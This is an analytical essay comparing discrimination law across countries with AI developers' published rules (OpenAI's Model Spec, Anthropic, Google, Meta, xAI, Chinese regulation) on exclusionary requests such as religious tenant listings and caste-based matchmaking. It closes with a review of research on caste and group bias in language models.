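In countries with strong equality laws, a person's freedom to discriminate shrinks as the relationship becomes less intimate. People may discriminate when choosing a spouse and often when choosing a housemate, but landlords who live elsewhere have less freedom and employers have very little. India and Japan don't fit this pattern well, since they leave private employers about as free as landlords. Human rights treaties alone don't make discrimination by private landlords and employers unlawful there, because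 the treaties mainly bind governments.

A person may also be free to choose but not to advertise the choice, as small landlords are under US federal law. In Britain, an owner who privately sells or lets the home he lives in may choose a buyer or tenant by religion, but he loses that freedom if he advertises or uses an agent. Many more people learn from an advertisement than from a single refusal that a group is unwelcome, and an advertisement also makes discrimination much easier to prove. This matters for AI models because users often want help with the advertisement, which is the part the law is most likely to forbid.

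Users can easily be wrong about whether a request is lawful. A Brooklyn landlord may have heard, correctly, that owners who live in the building are exempt, and sincerely but mistakenly tell the model that his listing is legal. A shop owner who moves from Pune to London may not know that the rules are different there. A lawful request can also seem illegal. A woman in Los Angeles who wants a flatmate of her own faith may seem to be asking for help with illegal discrimination, but a federal court has held that fair housing law doesn't cover her choice.

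### Who is liable when a tool does the sorting?

That ruling came from a long lawsuit against Roommates.com, a website for people looking for someone to share a home. The site required users to answer questions about themselves and the roommates they wanted, and gave them a blank box for additional comments. Two fair housing groups sued it for helping users discriminate.

The website relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for what their users write. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the western states accepted this defense only in part, according to Techdirt's *If We're Going To Talk About Discrimination In Online Ads* (2021). Section 230 protected the website from claims about the empty box, because the site had done nothing to encourage discriminatory comments there, but not from claims about the mandatory questions, because by asking them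 the site had helped to create whatever was unlawful in the answers.

The fair housing groups still lost in the end. In 2012 the same court held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't apply to choosing a roommate, because applying it would intrude on people's freedom to decide whom they live with. Since the users were doing nothing unlawful, the website wasn't liable for helping them, even though it required them to answer its questions.

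It is unclear how the 2008 ruling would apply to a language model. A property portal that required landlords to enter a preferred religion and used a model to write the listing would look much like the questionnaire. If a landlord types "Hindu families only" into a general chatbot, he supplies the unlawful part, as users did in the comments box. But Roommates.com only displayed its users' words, whereas a model composes the text itself. A developer would have a particularly weak defence if its model added "ideal for a Hindu family" to a listing without being asked. The Fair Housing Act's ban on "making" a discriminatory advertisement might also apply to whoever drafts one.

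The most important current case about AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its system and getting none. Some rejections arrived within hours, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the software could have inferred Mobley's race from his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution.

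The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the claims of disparate impact continue. She also had to decide whether a software company can be liable for its customers' hiring decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she refused to call Workday an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had handed it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

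In June 2026 Lin went further, holding that under California's employment law Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers were liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday had objected that California law shouldn't apply to people outside the state seeking jobs in other states and countries. Lin disagreed because the company allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

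That reasoning could matter a great deal to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also based in California. If an Indian employer used one of their models to reject applicants from other communities, the employer might be acting lawfully in India while the developer faced a claim in California. However, Lin only allowed the claims to go forward, and they concern software that scores applicants, which does more of the employer's work than a chatbot drafting an advertisement.

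Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It says that they consider only qualifications and that employers make the decisions. No court has yet ruled on whether the software treated anyone unfairly. Outsiders can't easily check this because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that the company's bias tests are confidential legal material, as Maatman and colleagues report.

The current dispute is about who can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's argument that, for most people in that group, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them. Workday added that applicants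 reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Britain's Equality Act forbids knowingly helping someone else to discriminate unlawfully, a rule that doesn't depend on how software works. A helper who reasonably relied on the other person's assurance that the act was lawful has a defence, which could apply if a landlord had lied about sharing a kitchen. It is unclear what "knowingly" would mean for a company whose model handles millions of conversations that no employee reads.

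Since 1985, Osaka Prefecture in Japan has forbidden private detectives to investigate whether someone comes from a Buraku district. The Buraku are descendants of a hereditary outcast group, and families used to hire detectives to check a prospective bride or groom. A family may still reject a match for that reason, but a detective may not help them find out. This is the clearest example of a law that restricts the helper more than the person choosing, and it applies to marriage, where people elsewhere have the most freedom.

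### The American retreat from disparate impact

*Mobley v. Workday* depends on disparate impact, and the US federal government has largely stopped enforcing that part of the law. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from it, arguing that it pushes employers towards racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates complaints of workplace discrimination, told its staff to close every investigation that relied on disparate impact. The EEOC had backed Mobley earlier in his case, citing guidance on AI hiring tools that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

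Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, tried to reverse the policy in court. The EEOC had closed her complaint that the company's quotas left no time for toilet breaks and that this was harder on women. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed her lawsuit against the agency because she had no standing to challenge its priorities. He noted that she could sue Amazon herself. The statutes haven't changed, so private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue, but a rejected applicant must now find a lawyer and evidence without the government's help.

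Some states are moving the other way. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* contrasts the federal order with new measures in New York and New Jersey. In September 2026 the Attorneys General of 14 states, including Massachusetts, New York and California, declared in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact remains part of the law and that a president can't repeal an act of Congress by executive order. The guidance creates no new duties and is openly a reply to the Trump administration, but these officials enforce their own states' laws.

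The federal retreat from enforcing disparate-impact claims doesn't affect "Hindu families only", which is direct discrimination. But if the Brooklyn landlord asks only for vegetarians, and simply doesn't want meat in the building, a rejected tenant would have to argue disparate impact, and would probably get more help from New York officials than from federal ones.

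## What do AI developers' published rules say?

An AI developer can forbid things that the law allows, so whether a model helps the Mumbai landlord depends on the developer's own rules as well as Indian law. Developers publish two main kinds of rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the developer can close the account of someone who breaks it. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how the model should respond. The Model Spec includes an example very close to the Mumbai listing.

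### OpenAI's roommate examples

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains two almost identical requests for a classified ad seeking a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn. One user adds "No white people" and the other adds "No parents".

OpenAI wants the model to help with both. In the first case, the model should write the advertisement without the racial exclusion and tell the user that it can't include the exclusion because that would be discriminatory. In the second, it should include "No Parents" as asked, and OpenAI lists a refusal as a violation.

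OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that it uses few examples and often picks ones near an important boundary. It also compares the Model Spec to a constitution backed by case law. So it seems fair to treat the two roommate requests as a precedent and ask what separates them.

The Fair Housing Act covers both race and having children, and the exemption for choosing a roommate applies to both. An older federal statute does single out race, but the reply that OpenAI recommends calls the exclusion discriminatory without calling it illegal or mentioning any law.

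The difference seems to come from OpenAI's own list of protected groups: "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." The "No white people" example illustrates a rule against hateful content directed at such groups, while "No parents" illustrates a rule against gratuitous abuse. OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats the two examples differently, but its reason looks more moral than legal.

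OpenAI puts its example of a housing advertisement that excludes people by race under its rule about hateful content. The placement is odd because the rule is mainly about slurs, insults and language that demeans or dehumanises people, and someone can exclude a group politely. OpenAI therefore seems to treat a published racial exclusion as demeaning in itself, however mild the wording.

The two rules also differ in whether they can be overridden. The rule on hateful content is at the "root" level, so neither an operator nor a user can change it. A property portal therefore can't get the model to allow racial exclusions by telling it that the portal's landlords want them. The rule on abuse is a default, which an operator or a user can override with an explicit instruction.

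OpenAI is usually reluctant to impose rules as firm as a ban on racial exclusions in advertisements. It argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. But a fixed ban settles a moral question for every user, including those who live where no law addresses such exclusions.

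### What the rules imply for the three cases

OpenAI doesn't discuss the three running cases, so the answers here are inferences.

The Mumbai listing is the easiest case. Religion is on OpenAI's list, so the landlord should get partial help. If OpenAI won't let its model write an exclusion for someone choosing a roommate, it is unlikely to allow one for a landlord who lives elsewhere.

A Muslim couple would lose the flat whether the landlord wrote "Hindu families only" or listed the groups that weren't welcome, and it would be strange if landlords could avoid the rule by rephrasing. A model that read the rule narrowly might still find "Hindu families only" less demeaning than "No white people", because it names the people who are welcome rather than those who aren't.

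The word "vegetarian" is harder to judge because it would keep out most Muslims, but diet isn't on the list, so a model that followed the "No parents" example would leave it in. OpenAI also wants the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, which makes the model less likely to treat the word as a proxy for religion.

The shop owner's advertisement should get the same treatment as the listing if "community" means a religion or an ethnic group. The answer is a little less certain if it means a caste, because OpenAI's list of protected groups doesn't name caste. But the list ends in "etc.", and caste is much more like race or religion than like being a parent. The model would probably write the advertisement and leave out the restriction.

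The Parsi trust can't expect an exception for being small. In OpenAI's example, the excluded people are white, the largest racial group in the United States, so OpenAI is protecting any racial group, not just disadvantaged ones. By the same reasoning, a model would also remove the exclusion from a listing that turned away Hindus in favour of Parsis.

The Pune family's request is the hardest to classify. A profile that mentions the daughter's caste doesn't insult anyone, so the rule on hateful content barely applies. OpenAI's "Uphold fairness" rule, also at the root level, is more relevant to the shortlist. Under this rule, a model helping users make decisions shouldn't show preference based on protected traits "unless legally or contextually required".

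On the first of two possible readings, this rule covers only bias that the model itself introduces. OpenAI's example supports this reading. A user submits the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem under the names Mike and Maria, and the model should give both the same score. Any bias there would come from the model, because nobody asked it to favour Mike. But the Pune family chose the criterion themselves, and the model would only be applying it.

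On the second reading, the rule also covers the user's preferences. The family would then need to show that the context "requires" a caste restriction, and showing that such restrictions are usual would not be enough. A model following this reading would decline to filter by caste, whatever the custom in Pune.

The first reading seems more plausible for marriage. OpenAI's list of protected groups also includes gender, so the second reading, applied strictly, would stop a model from helping a woman who wants to meet only men. OpenAI can't have intended that. Once it accepts that people may choose a partner by a protected trait, OpenAI needs a further reason to treat caste differently from gender or religion, and the fairness rule doesn't contain one.

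Other parts of the Model Spec also favour helping the family. OpenAI wants its model to refuse only when a rule requires it, and not to moralise or enforce laws or morality. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, the model should write it without asking for an ethical justification. But OpenAI wants the model to consider the plausible goals of third parties when it interprets an instruction. The Dalit engineer is one of those third parties, though OpenAI doesn't say how much weight his goals should get.

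### If the landlord writes the listing himself

The landlord may be able to get more help by writing a draft first. OpenAI makes an exception for requests to transform text that the user has supplied, such as translating it, paraphrasing it or correcting the grammar. The model should comply even if it would normally have to avoid the resulting text as "restricted or sensitive", a category that includes hateful content. OpenAI reasons that the model adds very little risk because the user already has the text and many simpler tools could translate it.

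So if the landlord writes "vegetarian Hindu families only" and asks for a Marathi translation, the model should apparently translate all of it. A separate rule bars the model from making changes to a text that the user didn't ask for, so quietly dropping "Hindu" would break that rule. In a chat, the model may point out a problem.

The exception doesn't override OpenAI's other rules, including its rule against facilitating illicit behaviour. A Brooklyn landlord's listing would break the law, so the model may have to decline to translate it even though it could translate the Mumbai one.

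Local law can add a restriction under OpenAI's rules, which is one of the few ways it changes the result. OpenAI wants its models to operate within applicable law, which can depend on where the operator and the user are. But nothing in its rule on hateful content makes an exclusion acceptable because it is lawful, so proving that his listing is legal doesn't help the Mumbai landlord.

Location would matter more if a landlord asked for "no parents". The roommate example suggests that OpenAI has no moral objection to this wording, but a Brooklyn landlord who published it would probably break federal housing law. The model might reasonably ask where the flat is. OpenAI forbids it to ask users about their intent when deciding whether to refuse, but that rule doesn't cover a question about location.

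### Red lines and localisation

The Model Spec begins with a few "red-line principles", commitments that apply wherever OpenAI's models are in use. In one, OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", manipulation, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI doesn't define exclusion or specify what people would have to be excluded from for the principle to apply.

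The words around "targeted exclusion" suggest that OpenAI was thinking of something larger than a single listing, such as a government that uses AI to shut a minority out of public life. A broad reading would cover any listing that turns away a particular group, including "No parents", which OpenAI wants the model to write. The word "scaled" could still matter to operators. A property portal that used a model to screen out Muslims from thousands of enquiries would come much closer to the red line than one landlord with one flat. A matrimonial site that filtered millions of profiles by caste might too, even if each family's preference did not.

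OpenAI also commits to limiting localisation, which means adapting one global model to a country's language, law and customs. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localisation can't override any rule above the weakest level, except where the law requires it. OpenAI encourages operators to follow the same principle but doesn't require it, though operators can't change the root rules in any case.

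OpenAI's statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sounds more accommodating. OpenAI had been discussing with governments how countries that can't build their own frontier models might adapt one of OpenAI's. The statement says an AI system has to be locally relevant, which means using local languages and accents, respecting local laws and "reflecting cultural norms and values".

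OpenAI does not discuss what should happen when the cultural norm is the exclusion itself, but its order of priority suggests an answer. In the same statement, OpenAI repeats the red lines and promises that localising ChatGPT won't override the binding rules in the Model Spec. Localisation may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. A version of ChatGPT for India could therefore respond sympathetically in Marathi to the landlord's worries about meat in the kitchen and explain why it had left out "Hindu families only", but it couldn't put the words back.

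The Pune shortlist is different because no binding rule clearly forbids it. If OpenAI follows what it says about cultural norms, those norms should have the most influence in cases like this.

In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the user's likely location changes what background the model offers, but not whether it helps. When a user known to be in the United States asks whether all lives matter, the model should agree and add that people who reject the Black Lives Matter movement have used this phrase. When someone asks a similar question in Korean, the model should agree without the explanation.

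OpenAI has little public experience with harder cases. In its February statement, it names one pilot, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI also says that governments consistently ask it for local adaptation. A government that speaks mainly for the majority may be a poor guide to its country's norms on caste or religion.

### The October 2026 revision

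OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since it published the roommate pair. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. In a much larger revision on 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

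Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged and judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and operators can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. However, OpenAI may have changed or dropped the roommate examples, so they are best taken as its position in October 2025.

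The addition most relevant to exclusionary requests is a default on following relevant social norms. If the rule on hateful content is still binding, the new default shouldn't help the Mumbai landlord, because a default can't override a fixed rule. It may help the Pune family, because marrying within one's caste is clearly a social norm.

This default belongs to the value of care, but according to Newsroom America, care also includes attention to the circumstances of the people a decision affects. The Dalit engineer is one of those people, so a model that took this value seriously would have reason both to follow the custom and to worry about it.

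In a passage of the revision that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also expands on paternalism, warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. In the Pune case, the model could mention that the caste restriction would rule out some otherwise excellent matches. If the family still wanted the restriction, the model couldn't drop it on the assumption that they would eventually change their minds.

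A new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec affects what a model may infer about a user's customs. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model shouldn't turn a single request into a lasting preference, and that inferred preferences never override explicit instructions. When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. So if the landlord once asked for Hindu tenants, the model shouldn't add that preference to his next listing. If the Pune family had a Brahmin surname but never mentioned caste, the model shouldn't use the surname to restrict their shortlist by caste.

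Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The roommate pair is more instructive because its two examples differ only in which group is excluded, which shows where the answer changes. A similar pair about marriage would settle much of the uncertainty about the Pune family. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so even a clear example wouldn't guarantee the right answer.

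### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers' usage policies are less specific than OpenAI's examples and mostly regulate what customers do, so readers have to infer what a model should say.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 forbids customers to promote discriminatory practices against people because of protected attributes such as race, religion or sexual orientation. It doesn't name caste, but the list ends with a general phrase that covers other identifying traits. It makes no exception for lawful or customary discrimination. The Mumbai listing and the shop owner's advertisement therefore seem to break the policy. It is unclear whether the Pune shortlist does, because the policy doesn't specify whether a family's choice of a son-in-law counts as a "discriminatory practice".

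Anthropic also has extra requirements for high-risk uses, which include decisions about who gets a job or a home. If an operator's product gives consumers such decisions or advice, a qualified person must review the results and the operator must disclose that it uses AI. These safeguards could catch a model's mistakes or hidden bias, but they would do little to stop a shop owner who reviews the list himself and wants it biased.

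Google's guidelines for its Gemini app come closer to making the answer depend on law. They say that Gemini shouldn't produce statements that advocate discrimination against people based on a "legally protected characteristic". Religion is clearly such a characteristic for a tenant in Brooklyn, but it isn't for a tenant in Mumbai whose landlord is a private individual. Google probably means a general list of traits rather than a country-by-country test, but the wording allows either. It is also unclear whether a discriminatory listing counts as advocating discrimination.

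Google's separate policy on prohibited uses, updated in December 2024, bans hate speech and restricts automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as housing and employment. A customer may still use AI in these areas if a human supervises it. This supervision requirement resembles Anthropic's and has the same weakness.

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models released in 2025, forbids users to engage in or facilitate discrimination in employment, housing, credit and other essential goods and services. This is the rule that best fits the landlord and the shop owner, both of whom it covers. It doesn't cover the Pune family, because marriage isn't an essential good or service. Meta thus draws roughly the same line as British and American law.

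The rule appears under a heading about violating the law or other people's rights, and it refers to discrimination "or other unlawful or harmful conduct". The word "harmful" makes it hard for a landlord in Mumbai to argue that the rule covers only unlawful discrimination. Enforcement is a bigger problem than the wording, because anyone who has downloaded the model can run it on their own computer, where Meta can't see what they ask.

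Meta's Llama rules do not name caste, but its standards for posts on Facebook and Instagram list caste among the characteristics protected from hateful attacks. Those standards apply to what people post, not to what a Llama model writes.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a much shorter policy. The version of January 2025 asks users to obey the law, avoid harming people and be "a good human". It has no separate rule on discrimination, which leaves more to local law than the other policies do. The Brooklyn listing is out because it is illegal, but the Mumbai one is a matter of whether losing a flat counts as harm.

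### China

In China, the government writes many of the rules that developers elsewhere write for themselves. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer AI to the public to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. The duty applies when companies choose training data, design algorithms and run the service. Caste isn't on the list, since it isn't a major division in Chinese society.

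"Region" is on the list because prejudice against people from particular provinces is a familiar problem in China. In 2019 a court in Hangzhou ordered a company to compensate a woman it had rejected for a job because she came from Henan province. An advertisement saying "no one from Henan" would raise the same concern in China as the shop owner's advertisement does elsewhere, though few foreign developers would think to include home province in a list of protected groups.

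A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies should test their models. They should keep a set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including questions about each kind of discrimination, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. To prevent over-refusal, which means declining harmless or legitimate requests, they should also keep a set of questions that the model should answer, including some on culture, customs and ethnicity. The model should refuse no more than 5% of these.

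The standard doesn't specify whether a marriage profile seeking a husband of the same ethnic group counts as ethnic discrimination or as a question about custom. A company would train its model to refuse the request under the first classification and to help under the second.

### How the rules compare

The last three columns are partly inference, since none of these rules deals directly with a lawful exclusion that local people accept.

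| | Does it name discrimination? | Does it name caste? | Does local law matter? | Does local custom matter? | Can an operator change the default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (Model Spec, October 2025, with later revisions) | Yes, in the fairness rule and the roommate example | Not in its list of protected groups, which is open-ended | It can add restrictions, but doesn't excuse a religious or racial exclusion | A default since October 2026, below the fixed rules | Not for hateful content or fairness; yes for exclusions such as "No parents" |
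| **Anthropic** (usage policy, 2025) | Yes | No, but it covers other identifying traits | Lawful discrimination gets no exception | No exception | No |
| **Google** (Gemini app guidelines; prohibited use policy, 2024) | Yes | No | Possibly, through "legally protected" | No exception | Not for hate speech; high-risk decisions need human supervision |
| **Meta** (Llama 4 policy, 2025) | Yes, in jobs, housing, credit and essential services | Not for Llama, though its rules for Facebook posts do | Somewhat, but harmful conduct counts too | No exception | Not under the licence, though Meta can't easily check |
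| **xAI** (acceptable use policy, 2025) | No separate rule | No | Yes, it does most of the work | Not mentioned | Not if the use is illegal or harmful |
| **China** (Interim Measures, 2023; technical standard, 2024) | Yes, on eight grounds | No, but it names ethnicity and region | The rules are themselves law | Models should answer ordinary questions about customs | No |

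## What do models do when they get such requests?

Researchers have tested AI models for caste bias several times, but they have mostly measured bias that a model adds by itself, such as ranking an engineer lower because he is Dalit. They have rarely measured whether a model helps when a user, such as a landlord who wants "Hindu families only", asks it to exclude someone.

The test closest to the Pune family's request is the matchmaking audit by Naik and colleagues. They took 200 real profiles from Shaadi.com, half of men and half of women, and made 25 versions of each by combining five caste labels with five income levels, changing nothing else. They told each model to answer as a 25-year-old bride or groom and score each version from 1 to 10 on social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. Each model rated every version as a member of each of the five castes, for a total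 of 25,000 evaluations per model.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2, and BharatGPT, an Indian model tuned for Indian languages. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have since released newer generations.

Same-caste matches scored up to 25% higher than matches between castes. Scores also tended to be lower when the two castes were further apart in the traditional hierarchy. The table shows how many points a match lost for each step between the castes. A Brahmin and a Dalit are four steps apart. The figures are for candidates in the highest income bracket.

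| Model | Social acceptance, groom rating brides | Social acceptance, bride rating grooms | Marital stability, groom rating brides | Marital stability, bride rating grooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.39 | −1.79 | −0.70 | −0.95 |
| GPT-5-nano | −1.04 | −1.15 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
| Llama 4 | −0.92 | −0.87 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| BharatGPT | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.16 |
| Qwen 2 (1.5B) | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.10 |

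Caste affected social acceptance more than income did. When GPT-5-nano answered as a bride, it scored a man in the lowest income bracket about 0.7 points lower than one in the highest, a smaller drop than for a one-step difference in caste. On marital stability, the same income difference lowered his score by 1.4 points, more than a two-step difference in caste did.

Naik and colleagues don't discuss refusals. Their prompt asked for bare numbers in a fixed format, which gave a model little room to object.

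### Prejudice or accurate prediction?

Low scores for mixed matches could be accurate. The model had to predict whether a family would accept a match, and most Indians in Pew's survey wanted to stop people in their community from marrying out of caste. A matchmaker who told the Pune family that all their relatives would welcome a Dalit son-in-law might be misleading them.

Some of the results fit this reading, and a model biased simply against Dalits would not produce them. In Naik and colleagues' regression tables, which adjust for income, education and other traits, GPT-5-nano and Gemini both gave Brahmins the lowest scores for social acceptance when the rater was a Dalit. GPT-5-nano also gave a Dalit couple about the same acceptance score as a Brahmin couple (8.2 for each, with the bride rating). These results differ from the paper's own statement that Dalit candidates consistently scored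 lowest whoever was rating them.

Rank seems to matter as well as distance. Vaishyas are in the middle of the five groups, and when a Vaishya groom was rating, Gemini's adjusted acceptance score was 8.4 for a Brahmin bride, two steps up, and 6.0 for a Dalit bride, two steps down. GPT-5-nano's scores differed in the same direction, but by much less (7.4 against 6.8). The Bengali families who advertised for spouses in a newspaper mostly wanted their own caste and cared less about rank, so Gemini may be describing prejudice but exaggerating the hierarchy.

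The two small models gave the results that are hardest to explain as description. When a groom did the rating, BharatGPT's adjusted score for marital stability was 3.4 for a Dalit couple and 5.0 for a Brahmin couple. The partners in each couple share a caste, so disapproval of mixed marriages can't explain the gap. Qwen had a similar gap in social acceptance (5.2 for the Dalit couple and 6.8 for the Brahmin couple when a bride did the rating), although it scored the Dalit couple higher on stability.

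However, both models may just be bad at the task. BharatGPT also predicted a more stable marriage with a man on the lowest income than with one on the highest, which few Indian parents would believe.

Even an accurate prediction can exclude people, depending on how it is used. If a matrimonial site sorts profiles by a model's compatibility score, the Dalit engineer drops down the list because other people are prejudiced. The family might have been willing to meet him, but they may never see his profile or realise that caste affected the order.

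### Hiring, stereotypes and stories

Hiring is a clearer test, because an employer who asks for the best candidates isn't asking the model to predict anyone's prejudice. Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twelve engineering résumés and asked each model to choose three. Four résumés had surnames typical of the Scheduled Castes, four of the Scheduled Tribes, and four of people in neither group. They matched names to résumés at random and repeated the exercise 1,000 times.

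An unbiased model would have chosen candidates from the two disadvantaged groups about 67% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose them 16% of the time and GPT-4 36%. Adding three earlier hires to the prompt, one from each group, raised the shares to 57% for GPT-3.5 and 63% for GPT-4, which removed most of the bias, at least in this setting.

The other four studies by Zaveri and Shah concern assumptions about people in the models' answers. When the researchers asked for typical names of people in each of 128 kinds of job, Scheduled Caste surnames made up at most 4% of the names in any broad job category, although these castes are about 18% of India's workforce. The share rose when they asked for names in a particular district, but the models missed most of the real differences between districts. When they asked for names from every caste group, the models included more people from the disadvantaged groups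 but tended to put them in jobs that need less education.

The researchers then reversed the task, giving the models a name and asking them to invent a job and salary. GPT-3.5 gave every person with a Scheduled Tribe surname a salary below 50,000 rupees a month. The pattern was similar for the names of 6,077 real graduates of a leading Indian management school. The models saw only the names, not the degrees, so they may have been guessing from real averages. That doesn't excuse the results of the résumé test, where the models could read each candidate's qualifications.

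This kind of bias affects people who never make an exclusionary request. A shop owner who wants the best applicant from any community could still get a shortlist that looks as if he had asked for applicants from his own community.

*DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, 2025) compared how nine models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and four versions of Llama, responded to surnames and to openly named castes. In the first task, each model received two names with caste-linked surnames and a list of stereotyped words, and had to assign every word to one of the two people. A score of 1 means the model followed every stereotype, and 0 means no bias either way. GPT-4o scored 0.72 when one surname was from the top three varnas and the other was Shudra or Dalit, and 0.36 when both were from the top three.

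A model has to know the stereotypes to score highly on this task, but it doesn't have to endorse them, since the instructions gave it no other basis for answering. A high score is harder to excuse on the second task, where the model had to invent a person from each named caste and say which of them should do which job. GPT-4o scored 0.74 on that task.

In the second task, two Llama 2 chat models refused to invent people when the prompt named their castes. But the larger one had scored 0.62 on the surname task, so its safety training seems to have made it refuse when caste was mentioned but not when a surname implied it. Such a model might refuse to help a landlord who writes "no Dalits" and still help one who supplies a list of acceptable surnames.

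Some newer models may refuse less often. In a 2025 investigation of OpenAI's products, MIT Technology Review asked models to complete sentences with one of two castes. GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of 105 sentences, while the older GPT-4o was more likely to avoid choosing. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, produced stereotyped images of Dalits.

Models can also exaggerate the imbalances in Indian society. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The stories overrepresented the "General" castes and Hindus relative to their share of the population. In birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh, the General castes' share was 54 percentage points above their share of the population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced the caste imbalance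 in some states and overcorrected it in others, but had little effect on the religious imbalance in most states.

Yet the wedding stories contained far more inter-caste marriages than India does, often with themes of love and acceptance. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked the bride's caste and the groom's caste independently. If pᵢ is each group's share of the population, the share of mixed marriages would then be

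Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For three groups of equal size, that comes to two-thirds. The real figure is much lower because families choose within their caste, which the model seems not to have taken into account.

One OpenAI model wrote warmly about mixed marriages, but a later one gave them low scores when it had to answer as a bride or groom. The task seems to matter a great deal, and results from scoring profiles may not apply to writing them. These results may also be out of date, because OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Llama 2 is several generations old.

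### Treating groups alike when they differ

The caste audits count unequal treatment as an error, but a model can also err by treating groups alike when there is a good reason to distinguish between them. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and finds that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. One of them counts it as bias if a model's answers about whether to go on a date vary with the other person's age or gender, although these matter to almost everyone when choosing whom to date.

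Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. The set on American law is the most relevant to exclusionary requests. In one question, a synagogue is hiring an executive director, and the model must say whether the synagogue may restrict its search to Reform Jews, may restrict it to Presbyterians, or must ignore religion. The correct answer is that it may restrict the search to Reform Jews. A researcher with legal training collected 66 such situations, and the team reworded each about 15 times.

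Wang and colleagues use two scores:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

A is the number of times the model correctly distinguishes between groups, B the number of times it picks the wrong group, and C the number of times it wrongly treats them alike. D and E are the numbers of times it favours one group or the other when it should have treated them the same. A model that always treats people alike scores zero on the first measure, while one that always distinguishes between groups can do well on the first but not the second.

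The team tested ten models in late 2024, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. GPT-4o and a version of Gemma 2 scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias lowered its difference awareness in almost every case, even on factual questions it had answered correctly before.

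Newer models have the same tendency. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on the value-based half of the benchmark. A random guess would be right a third of the time. On questions where groups should be treated differently, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 17% of the time about which assumptions are more harmful and 40% about cultural appropriation. On affirmative action, it was right 77% of the time, but GLM-5.1 only 12%.

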